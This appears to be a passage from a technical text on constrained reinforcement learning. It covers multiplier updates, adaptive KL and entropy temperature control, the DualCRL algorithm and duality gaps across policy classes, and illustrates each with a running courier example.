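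The proportional term raises the penalty weight as soon as a violation appears and removes the increase as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term raises the weight while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. Neither term changes the final solution, because both vanish once the cost settles at the limit. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may cause instability. Combined with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies, their controller set a new best result on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards.

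The better control requires choosing more numbers, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. That paper also describes a second part of the method, which divides the objective $J-\lambda C$ by $1+\lambda$. Without this division, a large multiplier makes the gradient large too, and the policy changes abruptly. The division limits the gradient's size without changing its direction. At the courier's multiplier of 4, the return then has a weight of 0.2 and the damage a weight of 0.8.

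Girstl and colleagues call the basic update a proportional controller, because the *change* in the multiplier is proportional to the violation, while Stooke and colleagues call the same update integral control, because the multiplier itself accumulates these changes.

### Learning a temperature

The temperature of an entropy or KL term can be trained in the same way if the designer replaces the penalty with a limit. The first version of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains an actor and a critic with an entropy bonus, left the user to choose the temperature. The right value is hard to guess because it depends on the size of the rewards, and the agent's entropy varies unpredictably between tasks and during training. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) instead required a minimum entropy $\bar H$ and treated the temperature as the multiplier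 on that requirement.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the resulting loss for the temperature as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\,(\log\pi(a\mid s)+\bar H)\big].$$

The slope of the loss for the temperature $\alpha$ is the policy's entropy minus the target, so gradient descent raises the temperature when the entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. For a courier with no damage limit and a minimum entropy of 0.56 nats, the temperature settles at 3.64 and the courier drives fast 75% of the time.

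Someone must still choose the target entropy, but, like a KL limit, it keeps its effect when the rewards are rescaled. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same method to reduce the tuning that makes training on real robots expensive. The derivation gives each time step its own temperature, but Haarnoja and colleagues use a single temperature in practice as an approximation.

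For KL penalties, a different rule became common. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same penalty coefficient but different random seeds ended at quite different divergences from the original model, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted the coefficient $\beta$ to reach a chosen divergence. At each update they computed the relative error, cut off at 20% in either direction, and changed the coefficient by a proportion of itself:

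$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+K e_t).$$

This rule moves the coefficient in the same direction as the dual update but differs from it in two ways. First, it changes $\beta$ multiplicatively, which keeps $\beta$ positive without a floor and is useful when the right order of magnitude is unknown. Second, it corrects a policy that is closer to the reference than the target as well as one that is farther away. While the policy stays too close, the penalty keeps shrinking, which makes it easier for the policy to move away.

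The cut-off protects against noisy measurements but limits how quickly the penalty can respond. With $K=0.1$, the coefficient grows by at most 2% per update and needs 35 updates to double, however far the policy has strayed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a failure of PPO with an adaptive controller that started at 0.05. The reward began to fall midway through training because the policy had moved so far from the original model that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward than the paper's own method, but with a much larger divergence.

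### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Most recent work tries to correct a multiplier that responds too late. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a multiplier that moves too slowly lets the policy break the constraint, while one that moves too strongly makes the policy overcautious. The proposed remedies change different parts of the loop.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a better controller. It uses active disturbance rejection control, which treats everything unknown that affects the cost as a single disturbance, estimates it during training and compensates for it. The basic update and the three-term controller have the same form as special cases of this method. The evidence for the method comes only from simulation.

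*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty before the agent reaches the cost limit. It subtracts from the objective a barrier that grows as the cost $C$ approaches the limit $b$. While the cost is safely below the limit, the barrier is $-\frac1\tau\log(b-C)$ for a chosen constant $\tau$. Very near the limit and beyond it, the barrier continues as a straight line with slope $\tau$. The slope of the barrier acts as the multiplier, so the multiplier does not have to build up over the course of training.

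For the courier with $\tau=10$, the slope equals the required 4 when $b-C=0.025$. The courier then drives fast 22.5% of the time and earns 6.9. The loss of 0.1 equals the bound $1/\tau$ that Yang and colleagues prove for one constraint, ignoring an extra exploration reward they add. A larger $\tau$ reduces the loss. The penalty can never exceed $\tau$ per unit of damage, so with $\tau=2$ the courier would always drive fast.

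The barrier's advantage over the multiplier method comes early in training, before the multiplier has built up. Yang and colleagues motivate the barrier by saying that the multiplier method applies no penalty while the constraint holds, but this is true only while the multiplier is still at zero. In the courier's cycle, the multiplier on damage stays between 3.75 and 4.5 even in the slow rounds.

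The value estimates can also cause delay. A critic trained on $r-\lambda c$ has to relearn its values whenever the multiplier $\lambda$ changes, and Girstl and colleagues describe this relearning as slow. Their method learns where the agent is likely to go and keeps separate weights for reward and cost. It combines these weights using the current multiplier only when the agent picks an action, so a new multiplier takes effect at once.

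The penalty weight on a constraint can also change within an episode. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, compare multipliers that change once per episode with virtual queues, which act as penalty weights updated at every step. Their task is a mobile network in which each base station has an energy budget and each user has a limit on how often they may switch stations. The best queue-based policy came close to its final performance after a single training episode. Under tight budgets, though, its penalty weight grew too slowly, and it paced its use of the budgets badly. Rescaling the weight removed much of that disadvantage against the multipliers, which needed more training. Neither method guaranteed staying within the budgets in every run, so Jeong and colleagues also blocked any action that would exceed them.

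These papers test their methods on different tasks and don't establish that any one remedy is best. In all of them, the basic update is a reasonable baseline with the known weakness that it responds to violations after a lag.

### DualCRL

The methods so far train one multiplier or a handful. Bounds on visits or action probabilities need one for every state-action pair, and for a robot with continuous joint angles that means a function instead of a list. De Cooman and Suykens' algorithm, DualCRL, learns such functions. It has up to four trainable models:

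- a critic $q(s,a)$, which estimates values under the modified reward
- an actor $\pi(a\mid s)$
- a density model, which estimates how often the agent visits each state
- an offset model, which holds the multipliers.

The agent stores past transitions in a replay buffer. At each gradient step, DualCRL draws a batch from the buffer and updates the models in the order listed. The critic minimises the squared difference between $q(s,a)$ and the target $r+\tilde r+\gamma q(s',a')$, where $\tilde r$ is the current offset and the actor chooses $a'$. The actor maximises $q$, with an extra term if there is an entropy or KL penalty. The density model maximises the likelihood of the visited states, though in a small grid discounted counts can replace it.

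The offset model minimises a loss that depends on the type of constraint. In the table, $\hat\rho$ is an estimated share of time and each average runs over the batch.

| Constraint on | Loss for the multipliers |
|---|---|
| Accumulated cost | $\lambda\,(b-\mathbb{E}[c])$ |
| Visits | $\mathbb{E}\big[m_L(1-\rho_L/\hat\rho)+m_U(\rho_U/\hat\rho-1)\big]$ |
| Action probabilities | the same, with $\pi_L\hat\rho(s)$ and $\pi_U\hat\rho(s)$ as the bounds |
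| Transition costs | $-\mathbb{E}[m_c\,c]$ |

The first row is the basic update in another form. Dividing by $\hat\rho$ in the second row corrects for frequently visited pairs appearing more often in the batch. If the agent spends 10% of its time on a pair with a cap of 5%, the factor on $m_U$ is $0.05/0.10-1=-0.5$, so reducing the loss raises the penalty. DualCRL keeps the multipliers non-negative by resetting negative entries to zero if they are stored in a table. If a network outputs them, it uses the softplus output function $\log(1+e^x)$, which is always positive.

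A policy that violates its bounds has no finite optimal offsets, because the evaluation problem for that policy is infeasible. De Cooman and Suykens argue that this does no harm in practice, because the updates still point in the right direction and the policy changes before the offsets diverge.

The learning rates need tuning for each problem. De Cooman and Suykens advise updating the density model faster than the actor, so that its estimates describe the current policy. They report the usual trade-off between slow compliance and overshoot for the offsets. In both test tasks, they updated the actor every second step and the offsets every tenth. But their learning rates are constant, so the conditions of Tessler and colleagues' proof do not hold.

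The replay buffer adds another delay because it also holds actions from earlier policies, whereas the theory assumes samples from the current one. In the larger of the two tests, the buffer was as long as the whole training run, so under the loss as written, the multiplier on a cost responds to the average over everything the agent has done so far. When the constraint is a minimum on visits, a state-action pair that the agent has never tried is not in the buffer, so its bonus never rises if the bonuses are stored in a table.

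Training a network to output the multipliers also brings back oscillation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a gradient step on the network's weights differs from a gradient step on the multipliers, because the network distorts the size of the change. To counter this, the paper uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty on the violation that takes effect before the multipliers have adjusted. The argument also applies to DualCRL's offset networks, though the paper is about limits that must hold in every state.

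### What the DualCRL experiments measured

De Cooman and Suykens chose two small tasks so they could show the results visually. The first is the cliff walk described earlier, for which they used a value-based version of their method, without a separate actor. That version produces a deterministic policy, so they recommend the actor-critic version when the best policy may need to be stochastic.

A second cliff experiment combined two conflicting requirements. A KL term drew the agent towards a cautious teacher that kept as far from the cliff as possible. A bound on action probabilities required the agent to move down at least half the time from most squares of the top row, where the teacher would have stayed. The temperature fell from 1 to 0.01 during training. After 4,000 steps the agent copied the teacher. As the temperature fell and the offsets grew, the bound pushed the agent off the top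 row, and by 50,000 steps it had found the shorter path near the cliff.

The last task is to swing a pendulum up and balance it by applying torque. The designers capped the time spent in the upper right quadrant, to discourage swings up that side, and limited the average squared speed. They trained ten agents, recorded four test episodes of 200 steps from each, and mapped the visited states to compare them with those of agents trained without the two limits. The constrained agents swung up on the left and avoided the highest speeds. They still spent some time in the upper right quadrant, partly because some episodes started there.

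These maps show that the offsets steer behaviour in the intended direction and that several constraints can work together. They don't show how well the agents kept to the limits, because the paper doesn't report the size of the violations or the reward given up. In the pendulum task, De Cooman and Suykens compared the constrained agents only with unconstrained ones. Both limits were active at once, so the effect of each is unknown. They did not compare DualCRL with RCPO, three-term control or a fixed penalty tuned by hand, and they leave larger tasks and the effect of the learning rates to future work.

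### Signs of trouble

An engineer who plots the cost and every multiplier during training can recognise most failures. If both curves swing and the multiplier peaks as the cost falls back through the limit, the controller is overshooting, and a smaller step or a proportional term should help. In the courier's cycle, by contrast, the multiplier stays close to the right value while the policy jumps between extremes. Tuning the step narrows the multiplier's range but doesn't stop the jumps.

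Starting the multiplier at zero normally causes violations early in training. The courier does four times the permitted damage in each of its first six rounds. If the multiplier starts at 8 instead, the courier drives slowly for the first 17 rounds, earning 6 per round instead of 7, and its running average damage never exceeds the limit. A high starting multiplier makes sense when violations during training cause real harm.

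One common cause of a multiplier that rises without end is that no policy can meet the limit. The multiplier then rises at a steady rate or faster, which helps to distinguish this cause from others. For the courier whose slow driving causes damage of 0.1 against a limit of 0.05, the multiplier grows by at least 0.05 in every round, so it passes 50 within about 1,000 rounds. A cap on the multiplier, which RCPO allows, stops the growth but also hides the problem. If the cap is lower than the multiplier needed to meet the limit, the policy will still break the limit. With a cap of 3, for example, the ordinary courier would always drive fast.

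The other cause is a budget of zero combined with a softmax policy, which sets action probabilities by exponentiating scores and so never makes any of them exactly zero. Suppose the courier has an entropy bonus with a temperature of 1 and may do no damage at all. At a multiplier $\lambda$ its best policy drives fast with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda-4}},$$

which is positive at every finite price. Each round therefore adds a little to the multiplier, but less and less. With a step size of 1 it reaches about 10.9 after 1,000 rounds and 17.8 after a million, while the damage falls roughly as one over the number of rounds. The agent is approaching the limit without ever meeting it.

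The designer can remove the action from the agent's choices if it must never happen. If a small amount is tolerable, a budget slightly above zero lets the multiplier settle at a finite value. De Cooman and Suykens use such a budget to limit visits to the unstable squares. With a budget of 0.01, the courier's multiplier settles at about 8.6.

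## Which classes of policy the equivalence holds for

The derivations so far let the agent use any policy, but real agents choose from a narrower class. Some programs always take the action with the highest estimated value, a neural network can represent only certain policies, and a robot cannot react to what its camera doesn't show. In a narrower class, the dual value may be a return that no policy in the class can achieve while staying within the limit.

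### A test for the duality gap

For a given policy class, let $P(b)$ be the highest return of any policy whose average cost is at most $b$. If we plot each policy's return against its cost, a multiplier $\lambda$ corresponds to the line of slope $\lambda$ that touches the points from above. The height of this line at $b$ is the highest value of the Lagrangian for that $\lambda$, and the dual value is the lowest such height over all multipliers. As $b$ varies, the dual value traces the lowest concave curve on or above $P$. There is therefore no gap between the dual value and $P(b)$ if $P$ is concave, apart from a complication at the edge of what is feasible.

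$P$ is concave whenever the average of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. Return and cost are linear in the measure, so averaging the measures of two policies also averages their returns and costs. If the two policies are the best ones for the limits $b_1$ and $b_2$, then $P$ at the midpoint is at least the average of $P(b_1)$ and $P(b_2)$. The same holds for weighted averages. When the courier may randomise, $P$ is the straight line $P(b)=6+4b$ up to a limit of 1, and the gap is zero.

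An agent can always produce the average of two policies' measures by tossing a coin before it starts, then following one policy on heads and the other on tails. So a class passes the test if, for any two of its policies, it contains a third that has this averaged measure.

### All stochastic policies

The equivalence holds for the class of all stochastic policies. The policy recovered by division from the averaged occupancy measure depends only on the current state and has exactly that measure, as the hall and the office showed. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove the result for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and strict feasibility. They average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different sets of limits. An earlier theorem by Borkar guarantees that some policy has the averaged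 measure. It follows that $P$ is concave, and the Fenchel–Moreau theorem then gives a duality gap of zero. The return is not concave in the policy, but the proof does not require it to be.

A concave function is continuous in the interior of the range where it is finite, but it can jump at the end of that range, which here is the tightest limit that any policy can meet. If the designer sets exactly that limit, the lines may approach a height above $P(b)$. Strict feasibility rules this out by requiring that some policy stay strictly within the limit. A finite process with linear limits has no jump, because the problem is a linear program.

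Strict feasibility also keeps the multiplier finite. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ stays below the limit by a margin $\xi$. The dual value is at least the Lagrangian of $\tilde\pi$, which is $J(\tilde\pi)+\lambda^*\xi$ or more, and with no gap the dual value equals $P(b)$. Therefore

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{P(b)-J(\tilde\pi)}{\xi}.$$

For the courier, slow driving earns 6 and satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.25, so the multiplier is at most $(7-6)/0.25=4$, which is its exact value. A smaller margin would allow a larger multiplier.

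The proof also needs the reward and the costs to share one discount factor, because otherwise a policy has a separate occupancy measure for each factor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem by Feinberg (2000) that with many different discount factors, even checking whether a suitable policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows.

A zero gap concerns values, so training on the modified reward may still fail to produce the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses this problem, which is the subject of the next section.

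### Deterministic policies

Under a damage limit of 0.25, a courier that must do the same thing every time can only drive slowly, which earns 6. The line through the points for always slow and always fast has a height of 7 at 0.25, so the dual value is 7 and the gap is 1. The gap is zero at a limit of 0, or of 1 and above, because a deterministic policy lies on the concave curve at those limits.

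The penalty can still lead to the right policy. With any multiplier above 4, always driving slowly is best under the modified reward, and it is also the best deterministic policy within the limit. Only the forecast is wrong, since a designer who relied on the dual value would expect 7 and get 6.

A deterministic policy with memory can close this gap, because a courier that counts its steps can drive fast on some and slowly on others. At $\gamma=0.5$ the second step has a weight of 0.25, so a courier that drives fast only on that step does the permitted damage and earns 7. For any $\gamma$ of at least 1/2, a suitable choice of steps gives any share of fast driving between 0 and 1.

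De Cooman and Suykens advise against the value-based version of DualCRL when the best policy may be stochastic. This version has no step counter, and its policy splits its choices equally between tied actions. At a multiplier of exactly 4, the courier would therefore choose each of its two actions half the time and do twice the permitted damage. Exact ties hardly ever occur with estimated values.

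Designers may have good reasons to want a deterministic policy. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which makes its decisions hard to explain and account for. Recording the random numbers would make the decisions reproducible, but not easier to justify.

Such a designer faces a harder computation as well as a possible loss of return. Szepesvári shows this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard hard problem that asks whether a route through a network can visit every junction once and return to its start. Let each junction be a state and each road an action, and pay a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves the starting junction. With $N$ junctions, a deterministic policy that follows such a route is back at the start every $N$ steps, so its discounted total is

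$$1+\gamma^N+\gamma^{2N}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^N}.$$

A deterministic policy on a shorter loop through the start earns more than $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and one that never returns to the start earns 1. A lower and an upper limit on the total can force it to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. A deterministic policy satisfies both limits only if the route exists, so checking feasibility is at least as hard as finding the route.

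Stochastic policies avoid the difficulty by averaging over routes. With four junctions and $\gamma=0.5$, the required total is 16/15. If the network allows it, an agent can reach this total by following a two-step loop with probability 1/5 and never returning with probability 4/5, because $\tfrac15\cdot\tfrac43+\tfrac45\cdot 1=\tfrac{16}{15}$. The agent then satisfies both limits without solving the routing problem.

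Finding the best deterministic policy is still NP-hard with a single limit when the policy can depend on the whole history, as McMahan (2025) notes in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. With two limits, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

McMahan also shows that, for a fixed number of limits, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the designer tolerates small violations. His algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best permitted one and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. If there is no permitted policy, it may report that instead. The algorithm attaches a budget to each state. When the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to every state that might follow, so that the present cost plus the average of the new budgets stays within the old one. Rounding the costs keeps the number of cases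 small. The algorithm needs a known model of the process, so it is a method for planning rather than for learning by trial and error.

### Dependence on the starting state

As Szepesvári's two-state example showed, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts, even where the gap is zero. Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left in that example. With $\gamma=0$, an agent that crosses with probability $x$ when it is on the left earns $\beta x+1-\beta$ under the main reward and $1-\beta-\beta x$ under the second, which must not fall below zero. If $\beta$ is above 1/2, the highest permitted $x$ is $(1-\beta)/\beta$:

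| Probability of starting left | Best crossing probability | Best return | Best deterministic return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The multiplier is 1 in every row, so crossing is worth $1-1=0$, the same as staying on the left. The modified reward is therefore identical in all three cases, although the best policies are very different.

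The policy depends on the start because the limit applies to the average over all starts. An agent on the right always earns 1 under the second reward, and this surplus offsets crossings by agents that start on the left. In the middle row, an agent that starts on the left has an expected second reward of $-1/3$, below the required zero. A tester who always started the agent on the left would conclude that the policy breaks the limit. If the requirement has to hold from every start, each start needs its own limit.

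The example also shows that requiring a deterministic policy can roughly halve the best return within the limit. When $\beta$ is just above 1/2, the best return any policy can earn within the limit is close to 1, the maximum without the limit. The best permitted deterministic policy always stays on the left and earns about 1/2, the lowest return of any policy.

### Neural-network policies

A neural network can usually output any probabilities in a single state, but its states share the same weights, so it cannot set every state's probabilities independently. Suppose that for every policy $\pi$ there are weights $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ satisfies

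$$\max_s\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Paternain and colleagues call such a class $\varepsilon$-universal. Each step adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the difference between the two policies' chances of being in each state and taking each action. With discounting, the differences between their occupancy measures then add up to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $P^*$ be the best return of any policy within the limits and $D_\theta$ the dual value for the network's class. The resulting bound is

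$$P^*\ \ge\ D_\theta\ \ge\ P^*-\big(B_0+\|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1 B\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_0$ is the largest possible size of the reward and $B$ that of the costs. The term $\|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1$ is the sum of the optimal multipliers after tightening every limit by $B\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The formula applies when returns and costs are weighted averages per step. Paternain and colleagues define them as discounted totals, for which the formula needs a further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the proof leaves out.

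The theorem compares the network's dual value with the best return of *any* policy. The same quantities also bound the best return the network itself can achieve within the limits. The network can imitate the best policy for the tightened limits, and the tightening leaves enough room for the imitation to meet the original limits. Tightening reduces the return by at most $\|\lambda_\varepsilon\|_1 B\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and imitation reduces it by at most $B_0\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The network's best permitted return is therefore within the theorem's bound of $P^*$, so its duality gap is no larger than that bound.

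In the courier example, $\varepsilon$ must be very small for the bound to be useful. The courier's reward is at most 10, its damage at most 1, and its multiplier is 4, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $14\times 100\,\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.002$ the bound is 2.8, which is more than the loss of 1 from always driving slowly. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, $\varepsilon$ must be at most about 0.00007. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.0025, the tightened damage limit is negative, so no policy can meet it and the bound is infinite.

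Common networks do not meet the condition for small $\varepsilon$ either. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policies in the literature output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A robot that must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but never straight ahead, needs a distribution with two peaks, which a bell curve cannot approximate. Abrupt switches are also a problem. If a good policy always brakes on one side of a line and always accelerates on the other, a network whose output varies continuously with position must pass through intermediate probabilities at the line, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.

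This second failure is less serious than it sounds, because the proof depends only on the average error over the states that the agent visits, and an agent may spend very little time near the line. The bound is most useful for identifying what makes a gap larger: a coarse policy class, a long horizon, and a limit that is barely feasible or can be met only by giving up a lot of reward.

Paternain and colleagues also measured the gap on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges. The bridge on the shorter route was unsafe, and the agent had to avoid it with 99% probability. When the policy had a separate entry for every square and was optimised exactly at each multiplier, the gap practically vanished. They then made the policy treat groups of neighbouring squares alike. The gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent did not learn to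 reach the goal. Lee and colleagues extend the bound to limits on per-step risk, again for an $\varepsilon$-universal class.

### Agents without memory

The policy recovered from an averaged measure may use different action probabilities in any two states. An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to use the same probabilities in both, so there can be a gap even though the agent is allowed to randomise.

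Suppose the hall and the office from the earlier example look the same and each has one button. The button in the hall opens the office, and the one in the office gives a reward of 1. An agent without memory presses with the same probability $p$ in both rooms, so at $\gamma=0.9$ its return is $0.9p^2$. If it may enter the office in at most half of its episodes, its best choice is $p=1/2$, with a return of 0.225. The Lagrangian $0.9p^2+\lambda(0.5-p)$ is convex in $p$, so its maximum over $p$ is always at $p=0$ or $p=1$. The lowest value of this maximum for any $\lambda$ is 0.45, at $\lambda=0.9$, which leaves a gap of 0.225 between it and the best permitted return.

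Here no multiplier produces the best permitted policy, because $p=1/2$ never maximises the modified return. The penalty favours always pressing or never pressing. For the deterministic courier, some multipliers did lead to its best permitted policy.

The agent can close the gap by tossing a coin at the start of each episode and remembering the result. If it presses throughout on heads and never presses on tails, it enters half the time and earns 0.45. More generally, there is no gap under strict feasibility when the agent can use its whole history, because the history can serve as the state, but that state then grows without bound.

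Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, replace the history with a window of the latest $l+1$ observations and $l$ actions. They build a constrained process whose states are these windows, and strong duality holds in it if it is strictly feasible. This process only approximates the real one. If two different pasts lead to different beliefs about the hidden state, the approach assumes that every further action and observation shrinks the difference by a factor of at least $1-\kappa$. For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, discounted totals in the two processes then differ by at most

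$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If a designer lowers the cost limit by $\delta(l)$ in the approximate process, any policy that meets the lowered limit also meets the original limit. This doesn't help for an agent without memory ($l=0$), because $\delta(0)=2/(1-\gamma)^2$ is larger than any possible total. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=0.5$, for example, the error bound $\delta(0)$ is 200 and the highest total is 10. A window of $l=11$ reduces the bound to about 0.1, but even with two observations and two actions, there are about 8.4 million full windows of that length.

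### Teams that randomise independently

A team can have the same problem when its members cannot coordinate their random choices. Suppose two robots earn 1 whenever they lift a heavy parcel together. Each attempt to lift uses one unit of charge, whether or not the other robot helps, and the team may use one unit per step on average. If the robots lift with independent probabilities $p$ and $q$, the team earns $pq$ on average, subject to $p+q\le 1$. It can earn at most 1/4, when $p=q=1/2$.

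The dual value is 1/2, attained at a multiplier of 1/2. With this multiplier, lifting together has a modified reward of $1-2\times\tfrac12=0$, the same as resting, and lifting alone has a modified reward of −1/2. The best permitted policy has a modified return of −1/4 because its independent random choices waste charge on lone attempts. As with the two buttons, no multiplier makes this policy optimal.

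If both robots observe the same coin toss, they can lift together half the time and earn 1/2. The gap is therefore the value of a shared signal. Even robots that were trained together need to receive such a signal during deployment to gain this value.

### Uncertain dynamics

A designer who is unsure exactly how the environment behaves may want a policy that performs well and satisfies its constraints in the worst of several possible environments. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which this requirement creates a duality gap, even though the agent sees the state and may randomise.

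The agent earns 1 per step at home and nothing away from home. A second reward pays 1 per step away from home, and its discounted total must reach a threshold. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave. The attempt fails with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After a step away, the agent always returns.

The worst case for the main reward is that attempts rarely fail, because the agent then spends more time away, whereas the worst case for the second reward is that they often fail. Each policy is therefore assessed in two environments and has a different occupancy measure in each. The usual argument fails because a policy recovered from the averaged measure in one environment generally does not have the averaged measure in the other.

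At $\gamma=0.5$ and a threshold of 0.1, Ma and colleagues' formulas imply that the agent has to try to leave about 42% of the time it is at home. Its worst-case total is then 1.727, while the dual value is 1.755. The gap is real but less than 2% of the return. (The numerical illustration in the paper uses a threshold of 1, which no policy can reach, because the highest worst-case total of the second reward is 2/9.)

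A coin toss at the start also closes this gap. With probability 0.45 the agent commits to always trying to leave, and otherwise it commits to always staying. Its worst-case totals are then 0.1 and 1.755. This works in general because the worst case of a mixture is never worse than the average of the separate worst cases. The gap therefore comes from restricting the agent to policies that depend only on the present state. Ma and colleagues mention that Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved strong duality for a different set of policies.

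To avoid the gap, Ma and colleagues use an algorithm without multipliers. It improves the reward while all the limits hold, and when one is broken, it works on meeting that limit instead. They prove that it comes close to the best permitted policy, up to an error that grows with the range of possible environments. In a test on a slippery grid, it learned a longer, safe path, while a method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one. The test shows the value of planning for the worst case, but not whether the gap harms methods with multipliers, because neither method used them. Ma and colleagues note that methods with multipliers may converge despite a gap.

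### Conditions for KL terms

A KL penalty also limits the policy class, because it rules out every action that the reference policy never takes. If the courier's reference policy always drives slowly, the best return is 6 at every positive temperature but 10 at zero, where the penalty disappears. Gradually lowering the temperature would never show that driving fast gives a higher return.

The same restriction can make a cost limit impossible to meet. Suppose the reference always drives fast and the damage limit is 0.25. Every policy with a finite KL penalty then causes damage of 1, so the multiplier on damage grows without bound, even though the limit is easy to meet without the KL term. Strict feasibility must therefore hold among the policies with a finite KL penalty. This requires the reference to give positive probability to every action the agent may need in every state it may reach,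 including a rarely used emergency stop.

A very small probability is enough in principle, but it changes the temperature the designer needs. If the reference drives fast once in a million steps, the temperature must be about 0.31, instead of 3.64, for the courier to drive fast a quarter of the time. The courier's divergence from the reference is then 2.9 nats instead of 0.092, so a limit on divergence chosen for one reference can be far too tight for another.

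The policy class must also contain the reweighted reference, which is the optimal policy under a KL penalty. If the class lacks this policy, the best remaining policy in a single state is the one with the smallest divergence from it, by the identity that led to the soft Bellman equation. That policy's log ratio to the reference no longer cancels the differences in reward, so it no longer determines the reward. This matters for direct preference optimisation, covered in a later section, which trains language models by treating this log ratio as a reward.

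If the policy class lacks the optimum, a gap can also open when the designer limits the divergence instead of penalising it. Suppose a courier's reference policy drives fast 10% of the time, and the only other policy the courier can represent drives fast 50% of the time. The 50% policy earns 8, but its divergence of 0.51 nats exceeds a limit of 0.092 nats. That leaves only the reference, which earns 6.4. The dual value for this class is about 6.69, and a courier that could represent the reweighted reference would earn 7.

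## Why the trained offsets cannot simply replace the constraint

Training under a constraint produces a policy and a set of multipliers $\lambda^*$. A standard algorithm could then train a new agent on the fixed reward $r-\lambda^*c$ without measuring damage or updating the multipliers, but the new agent may break the limit even if the multipliers are exactly right. The modified reward can have many optimal policies, only some of which stay within the limit. The right multipliers also change when the environment does.

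### Ties under the modified reward

At a multiplier of 4, fast and slow driving are both worth 6 to the courier, so always driving fast and always driving slowly are both optimal under the modified reward. But always driving fast causes four times the permitted damage, and always driving slowly earns a return 1 lower than the constraint allows. A new courier trained by following the gradient of the modified return keeps its initial policy, because that gradient is zero everywhere.

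Adjusting the multiplier does not help, because the courier always drives fast at 3.99 and always drives slowly at 4.01. The multiplier is 4 for every damage limit strictly between 0 and 1, so the modified rewards for limits of 0.25 and 0.9 differ only in the constant $\lambda b$, which has no effect on training.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the use of optimal multipliers as fixed weights "the scalarization fallacy". With the multipliers fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. But in some constrained tasks, such as his two-state example, every deterministic policy is worse than the best stochastic one. A policy can therefore maximise the modified reward without solving the constrained task. The best constrained policy also maximises the modified reward, but so do infinitely many others.

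He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with equal probability, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she does. She should still randomise equally, because Bob could exploit any other strategy by changing his own. The courier plays a similar game against an imagined opponent who sets the multiplier $\lambda$ to minimise the Lagrangian, $6+4p+\lambda(0.25-p)$.

At $\lambda=4$, the Lagrangian is 7 for every $p$. If the courier always drives fast, the Lagrangian is $10-0.75\lambda$, which the opponent can lower without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the courier always drives slowly, it is $6+0.25\lambda$, which the opponent can lower to 6 by setting $\lambda$ to zero. The Lagrangian stays at 7 for every $\lambda$ only when $p=0.25$. Fixing $\lambda$ at 4 removes the opponent, so the courier no longer has a reason to prefer $p=0.25$ to any other $p$.

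Such ties are normal in a finite process with one limit. If we plot the best return against the limit, the graph is a series of straight pieces joined at corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. When the limit is between two corners, the policies at both corners are equally good under the modified reward. A limit exactly at a corner can avoid the tie. For instance, with a limit of zero and a multiplier of 5, the courier's only best policy is to always drive slowly.

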